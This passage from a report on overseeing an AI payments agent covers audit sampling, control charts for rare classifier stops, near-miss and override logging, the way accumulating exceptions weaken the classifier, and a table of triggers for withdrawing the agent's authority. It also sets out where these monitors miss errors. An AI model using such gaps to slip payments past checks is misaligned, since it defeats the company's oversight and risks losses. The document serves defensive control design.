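Seeds test known dangers, so the company also needs to look for unexpected errors by checking a random sample of completed payments from scratch. Such an audit is a poor way to measure a very low error rate. If the company audits 2,500 payments in a year and finds no errors, there could still be 876 wrong payments among the 730,000.

Sampling works better for repeated errors. If staff review 5% of payments, the lower end of the range in Utah's phase three, an error must occur 59 times before they have a 95% chance of having found at least one example. At 10%, it must occur 29 times. The company can improve its odds by sampling payments to new accounts more heavily, while keeping some of the sample fully random. It can also ask suppliers for monthly statements and have software compare them with its payments, which covers far more cases than a manual audit.

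A control chart shows whether a process has changed or is only varying by chance. The usual chart of monthly counts doesn't work for rare events. If one wrong payment is expected a year, the standard upper limit is 0.95 a month, so a single error exceeds it and signals a change, while a month without one provides almost no information. Quality engineers instead plot the time, or the number of cases, between events.

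The company can apply this to the dangerous payments that its classifier stops, about one every six days. One short gap is no cause for concern, since the next stop comes within a day 15% of the time. If the company checks each successive group of five and raises an alarm when five occur within eight days, it would get a false alarm about once in seven years. If the demand rate rose fivefold, about four groups in five would trigger the alarm.

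An unusually long gap also needs attention. The chance of catching no dangerous payments in a month is less than 1%, so if that happens, either the agent has improved or the check, or the clerk who confirms its flags, is no longer catching them. Seeds can help show which explanation is right.

### Near misses, overrides and exceptions

Every dangerous payment that the company stops is a near miss. The log should record which checks let it through and which one stopped it, because a payment that only the last check stopped nearly became a loss. A company that met its target would have one loss and about 72 near misses a year, a ratio within the range that Bridges and colleagues expect in process plants. If the log contains only five near misses for the year, staff are probably not recording most of them.

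Clerks can override a check to release a payment it has stopped. Most overrides are correct because most flags are false, so counting overrides reveals little. Auditing a random one in ten overrides would take about half an hour a week and would show whether clerks release payments without reviewing them.

Exceptions do more damage as they accumulate. Suppose managers add three standing exceptions to the classifier each month, each covering 0.5% of payments. After a year, 18% of payments skip the classifier. If dangerous payments are spread evenly, the effective miss rate rises from 17% to 32%, although tests of the classifier alone still give 17%. If each exception expires after three months, the share of payments that skip the classifier levels off at 4.5% and the effective miss rate at 21%.

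### When to withdraw authority

Before the company extends the agent's authority, it should write down what would make it reduce that authority. After an incident, managers who depend on the agent will find reasons to treat the problem as a one-off. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it doesn't specify any results that would require the state to do so. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can request fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan isn't good enough.

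For the payments agent, the triggers might look like this.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The classifier stops nothing for a day | All payments wait until someone has tested the classifier |
| Five dangerous proposals within eight days | A person approves every payment to a new account |
| A clerk misses 4 of 10 seeds in a month | Another trained clerk takes over the queue |
| Three wrong payments within a year | The agent goes back one step for that kind of payment |
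| More than 5% of payments skip a check | Managers can't add exceptions until the share falls |
| A new model, prompt or tool | The agent returns to shadow mode until staff have finished the replay |

A company that exactly met its target would still have three or more wrong payments in 8% of years, so the fourth trigger will sometimes reduce the agent's authority because of chance alone. But an extra period of review costs the company less than leaving a faulty agent in charge. The payment system should apply the first two triggers automatically, and any clerk on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. Restoring the agent's authority should require a manager's decision and new evidence.

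These triggers are useful only if people can take over the work. One person can review every payment to a new account, since about 27 a day at ten minutes each takes four and a half hours. Reviewing all 2,000 daily payments with the same care would take about 42 people. The company should therefore decide in advance which suppliers it would pay first and how long the others could wait, and practise running that way for a day.
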